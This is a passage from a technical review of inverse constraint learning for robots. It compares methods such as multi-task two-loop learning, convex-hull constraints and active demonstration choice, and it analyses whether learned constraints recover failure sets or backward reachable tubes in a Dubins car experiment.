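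In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the predicted and true unsafe regions, defined as the area in both regions divided by the area in at least one. Their method averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE, even though ICSDICE also learned from the potentially unsafe recordings. A planner using their method's maps still entered the obstacles. In the Zigzag maze, it spent 9.3% of its time steps inside them, compared with 20.9% for ICSDICE. A planner with the true map spent 6.0% there because its controller cut corners.

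On five tasks with simulated walking and running robots, the new method reduced violations by between 34.6% and 96.8% relative to ICSDICE. A four-legged robot that had to stay on one side of a line broke the constraint in 15 of every 1,000 time steps instead of 82, and also earned slightly more reward. On another task with a four-legged robot, violations fell from 87.5 to 2.8 per 1,000 steps, but the reward dropped by a tenth. A robot with the first task's violation rate would still need a separate safeguard.

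In a simpler experiment, the learner knew that the constraint was a line and had to find only its position, which was −3. From one demonstration by the four-legged robot, Zhang and colleagues' method placed the line at −2.05, which forbids almost one unit of safe ground. ICSDICE placed it at −3.99, which permits almost one unit of unsafe ground. For a simulated two-legged runner with the same true line, their method estimated −2.98 and ICSDICE estimated −1.23. Zhang and colleagues' method still requires a known reward, and its labels become less reliable as the simulated stretches move away from the recorded ones, where there is no data to correct the learned dynamics.

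### Experts with different objectives

The methods so far assume that all demonstrators want the same thing. If some drivers prefer the fastest route and others the most scenic one, a model with a single reward may wrongly attribute this difference in preference to a constraint. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) allows several types of expert, each with its own reward, who all obey the same constraint. The demonstrations are not labelled by type, so the algorithm estimates the probability that each trajectory belongs to each type. It then updates each type's reward by maximum-entropy IRL and adds forbidden states greedily, as Scobee and Sastry do. It repeats these steps for several rounds.

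Shah and colleagues tested it on grids with grass, rocks and water, where one type of expert preferred grass, the other preferred rocks, and neither could enter the water. The algorithm learned both preferences and identified the water as forbidden. On a 5-by-5 grid, its mean squared error was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a version of Scobee and Sastry's method and 0.36 for Malik and colleagues'. If each cell is counted as either forbidden or free, an error of 0.027 means less than one wrong cell on the whole grid, and 0.25 means about six.

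The separate types explain little of this improvement. When Shah and colleagues forced their algorithm to use one type for everybody, the error over 50 repetitions was 0.0267, compared with 0.0233 for two types, and the results varied by more than 0.03 from one repetition to the next. The single-type version had nearly all of the advantage over the older methods. That advantage more likely comes from learning the reward from the data, whereas the older methods take the reward as given.

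The user must also choose the number of types in advance, and the algorithm still forbids some harmless cells that neither type of expert visited. These false constraints became rarer with more demonstrations and slightly more common on larger grids, where 20 trajectories cover a smaller share of the cells. A single visit removes a cell from the candidates, so the algorithm wrongly forbids fewer cells when the experts have varied goals. Learning one constraint from many tasks, as Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) do in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, has the same advantage.

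## Learning one constraint shared by many tasks

An algorithm trained only on recordings of someone making toast could mark the sink as forbidden, because no recording shows a hand in it. A recording of the same person washing up would show that the sink is allowed. Kim and colleagues build on this difference between chores. The rule against breaking plates holds for all of them, but each chore takes the person to different parts of the kitchen, and the rule must allow every place the person uses.

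### Why one task leaves the constraint undetermined

Inferring a constraint from one task is ill-posed, meaning the data do not single out one answer, because constraints that differ only in states the expert never visited fit the demonstrations equally well. One constraint that fits perfectly forbids everything the expert did not do. The likelihood method favours this constraint unless a penalty or threshold prevents it, and Kim and colleagues point out that methods based on reinforcement learning have the same bias. These methods commonly reward a policy for some randomness, so the policy visits every reachable state occasionally. The expert does not, so the constraint that best separates the policy from the expert forbids every state the expert missed.

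A learned constraint that forbids too much does little harm while the robot repeats the demonstrated task, because the robot can copy the expert. Under a new reward, however, the same constraint may block every path to the goal. More demonstrations of the same task add little, since a good expert takes much the same path each time.

### The inner and outer loops

The method assumes K tasks in one environment that share the same dynamics and constraint but have different known rewards r_k. It searches for a cost function c, which assigns each state and action a number between −1 and 1. As before, J(π, f) is the expected total of f when the robot follows policy π, here over an episode of T steps.

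The inner loop takes the current c as given and trains one policy for each task:

π_k = the policy π that maximises J(π, r_k), subject to J(π, c) ≤ δ,

where δ is the permitted total cost. To solve this, the algorithm trains the policy on r_k − λ_k c and adjusts the multiplier λ_k as it goes. If the policy exceeds the permitted cost, λ_k rises, and if the policy stays below it, λ_k falls, though never below zero.

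The outer loop then holds the policies fixed and chooses a new cost function:

c = the function that maximises (1/K) × the sum over tasks of [ J(π_k, c) − J(π_k^E, c) ],

where π_k^E is the expert's policy for task k. The first term is an average over the policies from every round so far. If it covered only the latest ones, the algorithm could reopen a forbidden shortcut as soon as the policies stopped using it. A further term, called a regulariser, keeps c from changing too sharply between rounds.

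Qadri and colleagues, who later ran this algorithm on a simulated car, describe the outer loop as training a classifier to distinguish the learners' states from the experts'. In Kim and colleagues' code, a neural network learns to output 1 on states from the learners and −1 on states from the experts, so states that only the learners visit get a high cost. As in Malik and colleagues' training, the two loops alternate until the learners can no longer gain reward by taking shortcuts that the experts avoided.

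Learning from several tasks helps because the outer objective adds up the evidence from all of them. Suppose in one task the learner spends two steps in an open cell and the expert spends none. A penalty of 1 per step in that cell raises the objective by 2, so an algorithm with only this task forbids the cell. In a second task, the learner spends three steps in the cell and the expert spends six. With both tasks, the penalty changes the objective by 2 + (3 − 6) = −1, so the cell stays open.

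The multipliers also matter more with many tasks than with one. Hugessen and colleagues showed that with a single task, the learner can often absorb λ into the cost. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that one penalty shared by all tasks can fail. For example, a rule might allow a delivery robot an average of at most ten seconds per trip on a lawn, where each second gains 1 unit of reward in one task and 5 in another. With a shared penalty of 3 per second, the robot avoids the lawn completely in the first task, although the rule allows ten seconds, and still gains by staying on it as long as possible in the second. Separate multipliers can settle at 1 for the first task and 5 for the second. Kim and colleagues note that their method avoids the impossibility result because it uses separate multipliers. If the rule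 banned the lawn outright, one sufficiently large penalty would work for both tasks.

### When the learned policy is safe

For a single task, Kim and colleagues prove a guarantee under these conditions: the true constraint c* belongs to the class of functions that the outer loop searches, this class is convex and compact, and the inner loop finds the best policy each time. The permitted cost δ equals the expert's own cost under c. Then at least one of the constraints produced along the way leads to a policy π with

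J(π, r) ≥ J(π^E, r)  and  J(π, c*) ≤ J(π^E, c*) + ε̄T.

ε̄ is the outer loop's average regret, which measures how far its successive choices fell short of the best single cost function in hindsight. It approaches zero as the rounds continue. The reward half of the guarantee holds because the expert's policy always meets the limit, so the inner loop could pick that policy and therefore does no worse than it. Neither half requires the expert to be optimal. The theorem does not identify the right round, so the algorithm uses held-out data to select a constraint.

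The guarantee covers expected totals in the demonstrated task. A policy can be as safe as the expert on average and still enter the failure set in some episodes. The learned c may also differ from c* in states the policy has no incentive to visit.

Recovering c* exactly takes far more evidence. A policy can be written as a list of how often it takes each action in each state, and its total cost is a weighted sum of these frequencies. The safe policies therefore lie on one side of a flat surface, a hyperplane, in a space with one dimension for every state-action pair. Locating the hyperplane takes as many independent points on it as there are dimensions. Each point must come from an optimal expert who would earn more reward without the constraint. A 10-by-10 grid with four moves per cell would require 400 such experts.

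Kim and colleagues consider this goal unrealistic and prove a weaker result for tasks drawn at random from a fixed distribution. They assume that each candidate constraint allows at least one policy and that the experts satisfy the true constraint on average. With enough tasks, the policies that the learned constraint gives for new tasks have an average cost at most (ε̄ + 3ε)T above the experts' and an average reward at most 2εT below theirs. The required number of tasks grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints and with 1/ε².

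Their proof implies that, with 1,000 candidates, about 530 tasks are enough to be 95% sure that the learned constraint permits the expert's policy in at least 90% of new tasks. This corresponds to ε = 0.1, at which the safety bound still allows an extra cost of 0.3 per time step, where a violation has a cost of at most 1. The bound is a worst case, and ten tasks were enough in their experiment.

### Speed and position limits for a simulated ant

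The first experiments used one task at a time and a simulated four-legged robot called the ant, which earns reward for moving in the positive x direction. One constraint limited its speed to 0.75, and the other required it to stay on or above the line y = 0.5x, so walking straight along x would eventually violate it. For each constraint, Kim and colleagues trained an expert with the true rule and recorded 20 trajectories. They restricted the learned cost to a linear function of speed or position, so there was little to learn beyond the speed limit or the slope of the line.

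They compared their method with an adaptation of the one by Chou and colleagues, which already combined demonstrations from several tasks. The original samples cheaper trajectories at random, and Kim and colleagues estimate that good coverage would take more than 30^1000 samples for a robot with 30 state variables and episodes of 1,000 steps. Their version instead collects high-reward trajectories from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and replaces the integer program with regression. It estimates the constraint once, without retraining the policy afterwards. The results are averages over three runs:

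| Constraint | Method | Error in the limit or slope | Reward relative to expert | Cost relative to expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Ten rounds | 0.000 | +72 | −134 |
| Position | One-pass baseline | 0.311 | −385 | +1,958 |
| Speed | Ten rounds | 0.006 | +47 | +22 |
| Speed | One-pass baseline | 0.246 | +28 | +135 |

In the position task, the true slope was 0.5. The baseline's estimate was off by more than 0.25, and its policy spent much of its time on the wrong side of the line. After one round, the new method's estimate was within 0.052 of the true slope, but its policy's reward was 569 lower than the expert's. Further rounds removed that gap. In the speed task, the new method's first estimate was as poor as the baseline's, with an error of 0.249. Much of the new method's advantage therefore comes from repeating the two loops. Because the baseline replaces the main components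 of the original method, the comparison provides little evidence of how the original performs on the smaller problems it was designed for.

Kim and colleagues also added random noise to the expert's actions. The algorithm no longer recovered the exact constraint, but the resulting policy earned more reward than the noisy expert and was just as safe, as the theorem predicts.

### A maze with ten goals

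In the multi-task experiment, the ant had to cross a maze from one of two starting positions on the left to one of ten goals in the rightmost column. It could pass through the simulated walls, but each step inside one incurred a cost of 1. The learner received the goal and the expert's trajectories for each of the ten tasks, but not the true map. This time the learned cost function was a deep neural network, with no assumption about the shape of the walls.

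To display the result, Kim and colleagues divided the maze into 100 cells, averaged the network's output over each cell, and called the cell a wall if the average exceeded 0.5. Counting the cells in their maps gives the following:

| Map | Wall cells | False walls | Goals walled over |
|---|---|---|---|
| True maze | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Learned from one task | 51 | 15 | 7 |
| Average of ten single-task networks | 52 | 16 | 6 |
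| Maximum of ten single-task networks | 69 | 33 | 10 |
| One network trained on all ten tasks | 36 | 0 | 0 |

The single-task network found every real wall but also marked almost a quarter of the 64 open cells as walls. A robot with this map could reach only three of the ten goals. Training ten separate networks and taking the maximum of their outputs did not solve the problem, because each network forbids open cells that its own expert had no reason to visit, and the maximum keeps the errors of all ten. Kim and colleagues do not report the minimum, which would forbid a cell only if every network did. The jointly trained network matched the true map in all 100 cells, and its policies matched the experts' reward and violations after one round.

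The experiment compares only one task with ten, so it doesn't show how quickly the false walls disappear as tasks are added, or whether four well-chosen goals would have been enough. The evaluation also uses the same ten goals as the training. The accurate map suggests that the robot could reach other goals, but evaluating a policy for an unseen goal would have tested the theory more directly.

The maze was also easier than a general control problem. A planner chose the route on the same 10-by-10 grid, and separately trained controllers moved the ant one cell at a time. This made it practical to solve ten constrained problems in every round. For a robot whose motion can't be reduced to steps on a grid, each problem requires a full reinforcement learning run, which Kim and colleagues list as a limitation.

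### Staying within the demonstrated averages

The two-loop method needs the reward of every task, which an observer of human drivers rarely knows. Lindner and colleagues' method, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), does not need these rewards. It describes each policy by its feature expectations, the average totals of certain measured quantities over an episode. The robot may use any policy whose feature expectations lie in the convex hull of the demonstrated ones, which is the set of all their weighted averages. With two features, the hull is the smallest convex polygon that contains the demonstrated feature expectations.

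Suppose the two features are the seconds a delivery robot spends on a lawn and in a crowd per trip. The true rule, unknown to the learner, is that their sum must be at most 10. The first three policies in the table are demonstrations, and the others are candidates for a new task.

| Policy | Lawn | Crowd | Sum | In the hull? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (demonstrated) | 2 | 6 | 8 | yes |
| B (demonstrated) | 6 | 2 | 8 | yes |
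| C (demonstrated) | 2 | 2 | 4 | yes |
| P | 4 | 4 | 8 | yes |
| Q | 5 | 4 | 9 | no |
| R | 1 | 1 | 2 | no |

P lies halfway between A and B. If the unknown rule has the form w₁ × lawn + w₂ × crowd ≤ b, the left side at P is the average of its values at A and B. Neither value exceeds b, so the average cannot either, whatever w₁ and w₂ are. The argument works for any weighted average and for several linear rules at once. The demonstrations must be safe but need not be optimal, and the learner does not have to work out what the demonstrators wanted.

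The method rejects Q, which is safe under the true rule, because a limit of 8.5 would forbid Q and fit all three demonstrations as well as the true limit does. It also rejects R, which spends less time in both places than any demonstration. A rule that the sum must be at least 3 would be strange, but it would forbid R and still fit the data. An engineer who knows that time on the lawn can only do harm could allow R by hand.

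Lindner and colleagues prove that no set larger than the hull can be guaranteed safe from the demonstrations alone, because for any point outside the hull, some linear rule permits every demonstration and forbids that point. A less conservative set therefore requires more varied demonstrations or more prior knowledge. If the demonstrators are near-optimal, the permitted set converges to the true safe set as they provide more demonstrations. In simulated driving through an intersection, the method needed about 200 demonstrations to achieve a high return. When too little data left the method without a feasible policy, the car stood still and failed the task.

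The safety argument fails if the rule isn't linear in the chosen features. If the product of the two times must stay at or below 12, A and B are exactly at the limit, but P, with a product of 16, breaks the rule. An engineer can avoid this by using a separate feature for each state and action, since any cost that adds up over an episode is linear in those features. But the robot must then visit states in the same proportions as some mixture of the demonstrations, so it can never enter a state that no demonstrator entered. Kim and colleagues object that a learner confined to replaying expert behaviour may perform very badly on a new task. Their objection is strongest for such detailed features, because with only two features, many quite different routes have the same averages.

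The convex-hull method with one feature per state forbids every unvisited state. In the two-loop method, a dangerous state that neither learners nor experts visit produces no training data, so its cost depends on how the network generalises. Kim and colleagues accept this because visiting the state would not help a policy trained for a similar task.

### Choosing the most informative demonstrations

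In all of these experiments, the learner uses whatever tasks the experts perform. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2026), the algorithm chooses the tasks. It picks a start and a goal, and the demonstrator supplies the shortest path between them that avoids an obstacle unknown to the algorithm.

The most informative parts of a demonstration are those where the path presses against the obstacle. To find them, the algorithm uses the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions to check whether each point could belong to an optimal path if the unknown constraint did not exist. If it could not, the point must lie on the boundary, and the same conditions give the direction in which the boundary faces. The algorithm fits these points and directions with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that provides both an estimate of the constraint and the uncertainty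 of that estimate at every location. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Draw several possible constraints at random from the Gaussian process.
2. On the boundary of each, find the point where the model is most uncertain.
3. Choose a start and a goal on either side of that point, so that the shortest safe path between them is likely to touch the boundary there.
4. Obtain the demonstrations and update the model.

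The best placement of the start and goal depends on whether the boundary bulges outward or curves inward at the uncertain point. The direction of the curve is unknown, so the algorithm requests one demonstration for each case.

Qiu and colleagues compared this with choosing starts and goals at random. They measured the share of sampled locations that each method classified correctly as safe or unsafe:

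| Simulated system | Active choice | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first obstacle | 99.96% | 97.88% |
| Unicycle, second obstacle | 100% | 99.12% |
| Unicycle, third obstacle | 99.56% | 94.92% |
| Quadcopter | 99.19% | 94.23% |

Both methods classified most of the space correctly, but active choice made fewer errors. For the third unicycle obstacle, it misclassified 11 of 2,500 locations, compared with 127 for random choice. The errors it removed in the unicycle tests were mostly near the edge of the obstacle, where the map determines whether a filter intervenes. For the quadcopter, active choice reduced the error rate from 5.8% to 0.8%. The quadcopter has 12 state variables, but the constraint concerns only its position in three dimensions. The researchers also tested a seven-joint robot arm in simulation and on hardware. They report that active choice produced better maps, but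 give no accuracy figures because a seven-dimensional space is hard to sample.

They call the required dataset "substantially smaller" and plot higher accuracy than random choice at each iteration, but they do not state how many demonstrations either method needs to reach the same accuracy.

Requests can be unsafe. A start or goal must be safe under the sampled constraint, but its probability of being safe under the Gaussian process has to be only 55%, or 30% for some starting points. An unsafe request in simulation only wastes computing time, but a person guiding a real arm would have to recognise and refuse it.

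## What a learned constraint represents: the Dubins car experiment

A competent driver with worn brakes will never approach a wall at 4 m/s from 5 m away, because the car could not stop in time. With good brakes, the same driver might do so every day. An algorithm that learns constraints from recordings of each case will therefore learn two different constraints, even though the wall is in the same place. Qadri and colleagues conclude that each learned constraint is the BRT of the car in the recordings, whereas earlier work had commonly assumed that inverse constraint learning (ICL) recovers the failure set.

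Qadri and colleagues support this with a proof and an experiment on a simulated Dubins car, a simple vehicle model whose state is a position and a heading. The paper has a January 2025 version and a revision published through the Reinforcement Learning Conference. The two differ in the amount of data and in their conclusions about transferring a constraint from one robot to another.

### Two constraints with the same solutions

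The proof begins with a lemma about two experts who both maximise some performance measure P(π) over their policies π. One must stay out of the failure set F, and the other must stay out of its BRT:

maximise P(π) subject to J(π, 1[s in F]) = 0

maximise P(π) subject to J(π, 1[s in BRT(F)]) = 0

The indicator 1[·] equals 1 when the state is in the set and 0 otherwise, so each condition requires the policy to spend no time in its set. The lemma states that the two problems have the same optimal policies. A policy that avoids the BRT also avoids F, because F is part of the BRT. Conversely, a policy that enters the BRT can no longer prevent failure in the worst case, so a policy that never fails must also avoid the BRT. The two conditions therefore permit the same policies, and the best of these are the same in both problems.

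A driver whose rule is "never touch the wall" and a driver whose rule is "never be unable to stop" will drive identically, whatever their destination, so no number of safe demonstrations can show which rule a driver is following. The same argument applies to any set that contains F and lies inside the BRT. It also explains why forbidding the states from which collision is certain, along with the obstacle, did not change Scobee and Sastry's likelihood.

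The lemma requires the recordings to run long enough for failure to happen. If every recording ends at a finish line 3 m before the wall, a car with worn brakes can cross the line at 4 m/s and crash after the recording ends. The recordings then contain states inside the BRT.

Safe data fit all of these sets equally well, so how the algorithm breaks the tie determines which one it returns. Chou and colleagues' integer program marks a cell as unsafe only if the cell is unsafe in every failure set consistent with the data. If the expert is optimal, the true failure set is one of those sets, so the program never marks a state outside it. A likelihood method that penalises the size of the forbidden set would also favour a smaller set over the full BRT. The conclusion that ICL recovers the BRT applies to algorithms that break the tie toward the largest set, as Kim and colleagues' two-loop method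 does.

### A classifier that compares two densities

The theorem concerns an idealised version of that method with one task. The expert maximises J(π, r) + H(π), where H is the causal entropy of the policy, the expected total of −log π(a|s) along a trajectory. The entropy is high when a policy spreads its choices over many actions. This expert therefore pursues the reward but sometimes tries everything that the constraint allows. Qadri and colleagues then argue in four steps:

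1. The algorithm starts without a constraint, and the learner maximises the same objective as the expert. Nothing is forbidden, so the learner visits every state s with some positive density ρ_L(s).
2. The expert never enters F and so, by the lemma, never enters the BRT. Its density ρ_E(s) is zero inside the BRT and positive everywhere else, because the entropy term sends it to every permitted state.
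3. The outer loop trains a classifier c to give the learner's states higher scores than the expert's. It maximises the average of log σ(c(s⁺) − c(s⁻)), where s⁺ comes from the learner, s⁻ comes from the expert and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Apart from an arbitrary constant, the best classifier is c(s) = log(ρ_L(s)/ρ_E(s)).
4. Inside the BRT, the denominator is zero and c is infinite. Outside it, c is finite. The states with an infinite score are exactly the BRT.

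The idealised algorithm needs only one round. A real network cannot output infinity, so in the experiment Qadri and colleagues limit its output to between −1 and 1 and treat a state as unsafe if its score exceeds 0.6.

This cut-off changes which states count as forbidden. Yang and Sibai build on the same two loops. They train their constraint network with squared error, using the usual targets of 1 for the learner's states and −1 for the expert's. The output that minimizes this loss is (ρ_L − ρ_E)/(ρ_L + ρ_E), which exceeds 0.6 when the learner visits a state more than four times as often as the expert. The example below compares the two scores using invented visit frequencies for four regions.

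| Region | Learner's time there | Expert's time there | Log ratio | Squared-error output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 30% | 40% | −0.29 | −0.14 |
| Detour around the obstacle | 5% | 20% | −1.39 | −0.60 |
| Safe corner that the expert rarely uses | 10% | 0.1% | 4.6 | 0.98 |
| Inside the BRT | 5% | 0% | infinite | 1 |

The theorem distinguishes the safe corner from the BRT, but a cut-off of 0.6 forbids both. A cut-off of 0.99 would separate them here if the frequencies were known exactly. But if 1,000 expert states are recorded independently, there is about a 37% chance that none are in the corner, and the corner would then look the same in the data as a region inside the BRT.

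### An expert who goes everywhere that is safe

The proof assumes an expert who drives right up to the edge of the BRT but never crosses it. Most people keep a margin. Suppose a driver can brake at 4 m/s² but never brakes harder than 2 m/s², for comfort. At 4 m/s, this driver always stays at least 4 m from the wall, although 2 m would be enough. The recordings match those of a driver who brakes fully in a car with weaker brakes, so the algorithm will learn that car's BRT.

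Yang and Sibai explicitly state the same requirement, asking for demonstrations that sufficiently cover the state space outside the true constraint. They point out that ICL will add to the constraint any safe states that their filtered policy visits but the expert does not. In the revision, Qadri and colleagues concede that full coverage by one expert is difficult to guarantee in practice. They add a remark about K tasks that share a state space, dynamics and constraint, replacing the single expert density with the sum of all K. A state's score then stays finite if an expert visits it in any of the tasks. States inside the BRT still have zero density, but so does any safe state that all K experts missed.

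The expert cannot reach some safe states, however randomly it behaves. A robot inside a completely walled courtyard could drive around without ever failing, but an expert that starts outside can never get in. If the simulator lets robots pass through walls, an unconstrained learner can enter the courtyard. The learner's density there is positive and the expert's is zero, so the algorithm labels the whole courtyard unsafe. The proof does not cover this case because it assumes the expert visits every state outside the BRT.

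Gaps in the learner's coverage cause the opposite error. If neither the expert nor the learner visits a state, the data doesn't show that it is dangerous, so a cliff far from all the rewarding routes may receive a low score. An inaccurate inner loop can also add false constraints. If the learner visits safe states that the expert has no reason to visit, those states look forbidden.

The expert must also plan for the worst-case disturbance, because the BRT accounts for even the most improbable sequence of gusts or slips. Suppose a gust takes a new random value every tenth of a second, distributed uniformly between full strength in one direction and full strength in the other. The probability that it blows toward the obstacle at more than half strength for two seconds is (1/4)^20, or about one in a trillion. An expert trained on a few million simulated steps would probably never encounter such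 a sequence, and would drive through states that only such a sequence makes dangerous. Those states would appear safe in the demonstrations, so the learned set would be smaller than the BRT that a reachability solver computes.

### Two cars and a round obstacle

Qadri and colleagues chose a system with three state variables because a grid can provide the true BRT for comparison. The car's position is (x, y), its heading is θ, and it moves according to

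ẋ = (0.6 + v) cos θ + d_x,  ẏ = (0.6 + v) sin θ + d_y,  θ̇ = ω.

The controller chooses the speed adjustment v and the turning rate ω. Each ranges from −1.5 to 1.5 for the agile car and from −0.7 to 0.7 for the non-agile car. The disturbance can add up to 0.6 to the velocity in either direction along each axis. The failure set is a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin, whatever the car's heading.

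| | Agile car | Non-agile car |
|---|---|---|
| Speed along its heading | −0.9 to 2.1 | −0.1 to 1.3 |
| Time for a quarter turn | 1.0 s | 2.2 s |
| Backing away from the obstacle against a push of 0.6 | retreats at 0.3 | slides toward it at 0.5 |

Both cars can set v to −0.6, which cancels the nominal speed and stops them immediately. Without a disturbance, either car could stop just before the obstacle from any direction, and both BRTs would equal the failure set. The two BRTs therefore differ only because of the disturbance. The agile car can reverse faster than a head-on push, so its BRT is only slightly larger than the disc. The non-agile car has to turn away before it can escape. If it faces the obstacle from less than one unit away, a steady push of 0.6 forces a collision whatever the car does.

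Each task was to drive from one pose to another without touching the disc. For each car, the researchers used PPO to train experts that were given the disc's location. PPO is a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that includes an entropy bonus like the one in the theorem. The January version used about 150 demonstrations per car, and the revision used about 200. The constraint network had three layers and received the full state, including the heading. The inner loop gave the learner a large negative reward for violating the current constraint, instead of using the adjustable multipliers from Kim and colleagues' original method. In the revision, constraint learning ran for five epochs.

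Qadri and colleagues computed the ground-truth BRT by solving the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation on a 200 × 200 × 200 grid until the values stopped changing. As expected, the computed BRT was larger for the non-agile car. The learned constraints, plotted at the 0.6 cut-off, were also larger for that car and resembled the computed BRT for each car. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to limited coverage, since each additional start and goal requires training another policy in the inner loop.

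The resemblance supports the theory, but the test would be stronger if the paper explained how the disturbance behaved while the experts were training. It gives the range of ±0.6 but mentions no adversary that picks the worst value. If the disturbance was random, the experts had little reason to avoid the whole worst-case BRT, and a perfect learner would have returned a smaller set than the BRT for the non-agile car. The enlarged region around the disc could then be partly due to a lack of demonstrations there, because experts that take efficient routes rarely spend time close to an obstacle.

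The car's heading can distinguish these two explanations. Right beside the disc, the non-agile car is in danger if it faces the disc but safe if it faces directly away, because it can leave at a speed of 1.3 against a push of at most 0.85. The true BRT therefore includes the first state and excludes the second. Experts driving to a goal elsewhere would seldom be in either state, so a coverage gap would make the network forbid both. Comparing the learned and computed sets separately for cars that face away from the disc would show how much of the match reflects the dynamics.

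### The reference set behind the scores

Qadri and colleagues also plot four classification scores for each car, which they average over three training runs in the revision. Accuracy is the share of states that the network labels correctly. Precision is the share of states labelled unsafe that are unsafe, recall is the share of unsafe states that the network labels unsafe, and F1 combines precision and recall in one number.

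These scores depend on which set counts as truly unsafe, and the paper is inconsistent about it. The main text presents the scores as evidence that the learned constraints approximate the BRTs. But the chart's caption, in both versions, describes a comparison between the estimated unsafe set and the "true failure set", and uses the symbol that the paper defines as the obstacle's location.

For the agile car the choice matters little, because the two sets nearly coincide. For the non-agile car it can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the BRT has twice the volume of the failure set. A learner that returned one of the two sets perfectly would receive these scores:

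| Learned set | Reference set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRT | BRT | 100% | 100% |
| BRT | Failure set | 50% | 100% |
| Failure set | BRT | 100% | 50% |
| Failure set | Failure set | 100% | 100% |

High precision for the non-agile car would confirm the theorem if the main text is right, but if the caption is right, it would mean that the network had learned the obstacle, contrary to the theorem. The caption may be a mistake, since the argument calls for a comparison with the BRT, which the researchers had computed. Scoring the learned set against both references would show which one was used. Until then, the plots of the sets are better evidence than the scores. Accuracy is the least informative of the four scores in any case, because a network that labelled every state safe would still score well if most of the state space is far from the obstacle.

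### Moving the constraint to another robot

For the robot that supplied the demonstrations, the BRT is the more useful set to learn. Engineers normally compute it from a known failure set to build a filter, and Qadri and colleagues suggest ICL as a new way to obtain it when the failure set is unknown. The BRT should also speed up later policy search by ruling out states from which failure is unavoidable. Mistaking the learned BRT for a failure set does no harm on the same robot, because computing the BRT of a BRT returns the same set. Errors in the learned set can still grow, because the calculation also forbids states from which the car cannot avoid a false obstacle in time.

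In the revision, Qadri and colleagues compare the failure set to a reward function and the BRT to a value function. A value function makes it easy to choose good actions, but it depends on one robot's dynamics. A reward can be reused on another robot, which is the usual argument for inferring rewards instead of copying behaviour. A learned BRT loses some of this advantage.

How much it loses depends on the direction of the transfer. For three cars with different brakes, the edge of the BRT lies at these distances from the wall:

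| Speed | Brakes of 4 m/s² | Brakes of 2 m/s² | Brakes of 1 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 2 m | 4 m | 8 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.5 m | 1 m | 2 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.13 m | 0.25 m | 0.5 m |

A constraint learned from the car with the weakest brakes forces the car with the strongest brakes to stay 8 m from the wall at 4 m/s, although 2 m would be enough. Both versions of the paper identify this drawback. The transferred constraint can also leave no solution. For example, if the car with the strongest brakes starts a task 5 m from the wall at 4 m/s, it is already inside the forbidden set, even though it could still stop in time. The revised version assumes that some permitted policy exists and notes that the optimisation is infeasible otherwise.

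In the January version, Qadri and colleagues warn about transfer in the other direction: a constraint learned from an agile robot is too small for a less agile one, which will probably enter unsafe states while it explores. Their revision focuses on the final policy and finds that it loses nothing. They take the agile robot's BRT to equal the failure set. By the lemma, a less agile robot that maximises its reward while avoiding the failure set will also avoid its own BRT.

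Both statements are correct, since the first concerns the training and the second its outcome. A safety filter that treats the transferred set as the edge of safety will let the weak car crash, just as a filter computed for the wrong brakes would. The engineer must instead treat the transferred set as a new failure set and compute the weak car's own BRT around it, which gives the correct distance of 8 m.

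The revision adds a case to the January version, the transfer from a moderately agile robot to a less agile one. Qadri and colleagues claim that this too produces an overly conservative policy. That claim contradicts their assumption that the moderately agile robot's BRT lies inside the less agile robot's.

Let g(S) be the BRT of a set S under the less agile robot's dynamics, so that its own BRT is g(F). The paper argues that a robot trained to avoid the moderate robot's BRT will in effect avoid g(BRT_moderate), and that this set contains g(F). Both points are true, but they would make the policy conservative only if g(BRT_moderate) were strictly larger than g(F), and the two sets are equal. From any state outside g(F), the less agile robot can stay outside g(F) forever. Doing so also avoids the moderate robot's BRT, which lies entirely inside g(F), so no state outside g(F) can belong to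 g(BRT_moderate).

The table shows this for the braking cars. When the car that can brake at 1 m/s² starts braking at the last possible moment, it is 8 m from the wall at 4 m/s, 2 m away at 2 m/s, and 0.5 m away at 1 m/s. The constraint learned from the car that can brake at 2 m/s² requires only half of each distance, so it never affects the car with weaker brakes.

A transferred constraint thus forbids no state that is safe for the new robot if the BRT it describes lies inside the new robot's own BRT. The agile Dubins car's BRT lies inside the non-agile car's, because the agile car can do everything the non-agile one can. If two robots have different strengths, neither BRT may contain the other. For example, if one car is better at stopping and the other at steering, each can escape from states that trap the other. A constraint learned from either car would then forbid some states that are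 safe for the other.

Yue and colleagues study the same problem for systems with finitely many states and bound how far a policy trained with a transferred cost can fall short of the best one. They assume that the true constraint is the same in both environments and that every permitted state receives some minimum share of visits, which is similar to the full coverage condition in the BRT theorem. The bound is the larger of a term that reflects the change in reward and a term proportional to d² sin²(θ), where d measures the error in the learned cost and θ is the largest angle between the two sets of dynamics, treated as subspaces. When the dynamics are identical, θ is zero and the second term disappears.

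In their grid-world experiments, learned costs remained safe and led to near-optimal rewards after transfer. The agent moved randomly 5% of the time in the original environments and 10% of the time in the new ones, and the reward for reaching the goal rose from 1 to between 2 and 15. These changes affect how often random moves occur but not which ones are possible, so a worst-case BRT would be the same before and after. The experiments therefore do not test a loss of control authority, for which Qadri and colleagues predict a change.

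### Separating the failure set from the dynamics

An engineer who knew the failure set itself could compute the correct BRT for any robot. Qadri and colleagues propose approximating the failure set by collecting demonstrations from robots with different dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and taking the minimum of the learned functions. A state then counts as unsafe only if every constraint forbids it. The resulting set is the intersection of the BRTs, which must contain the failure set because each BRT does. They leave testing this proposal to future work.

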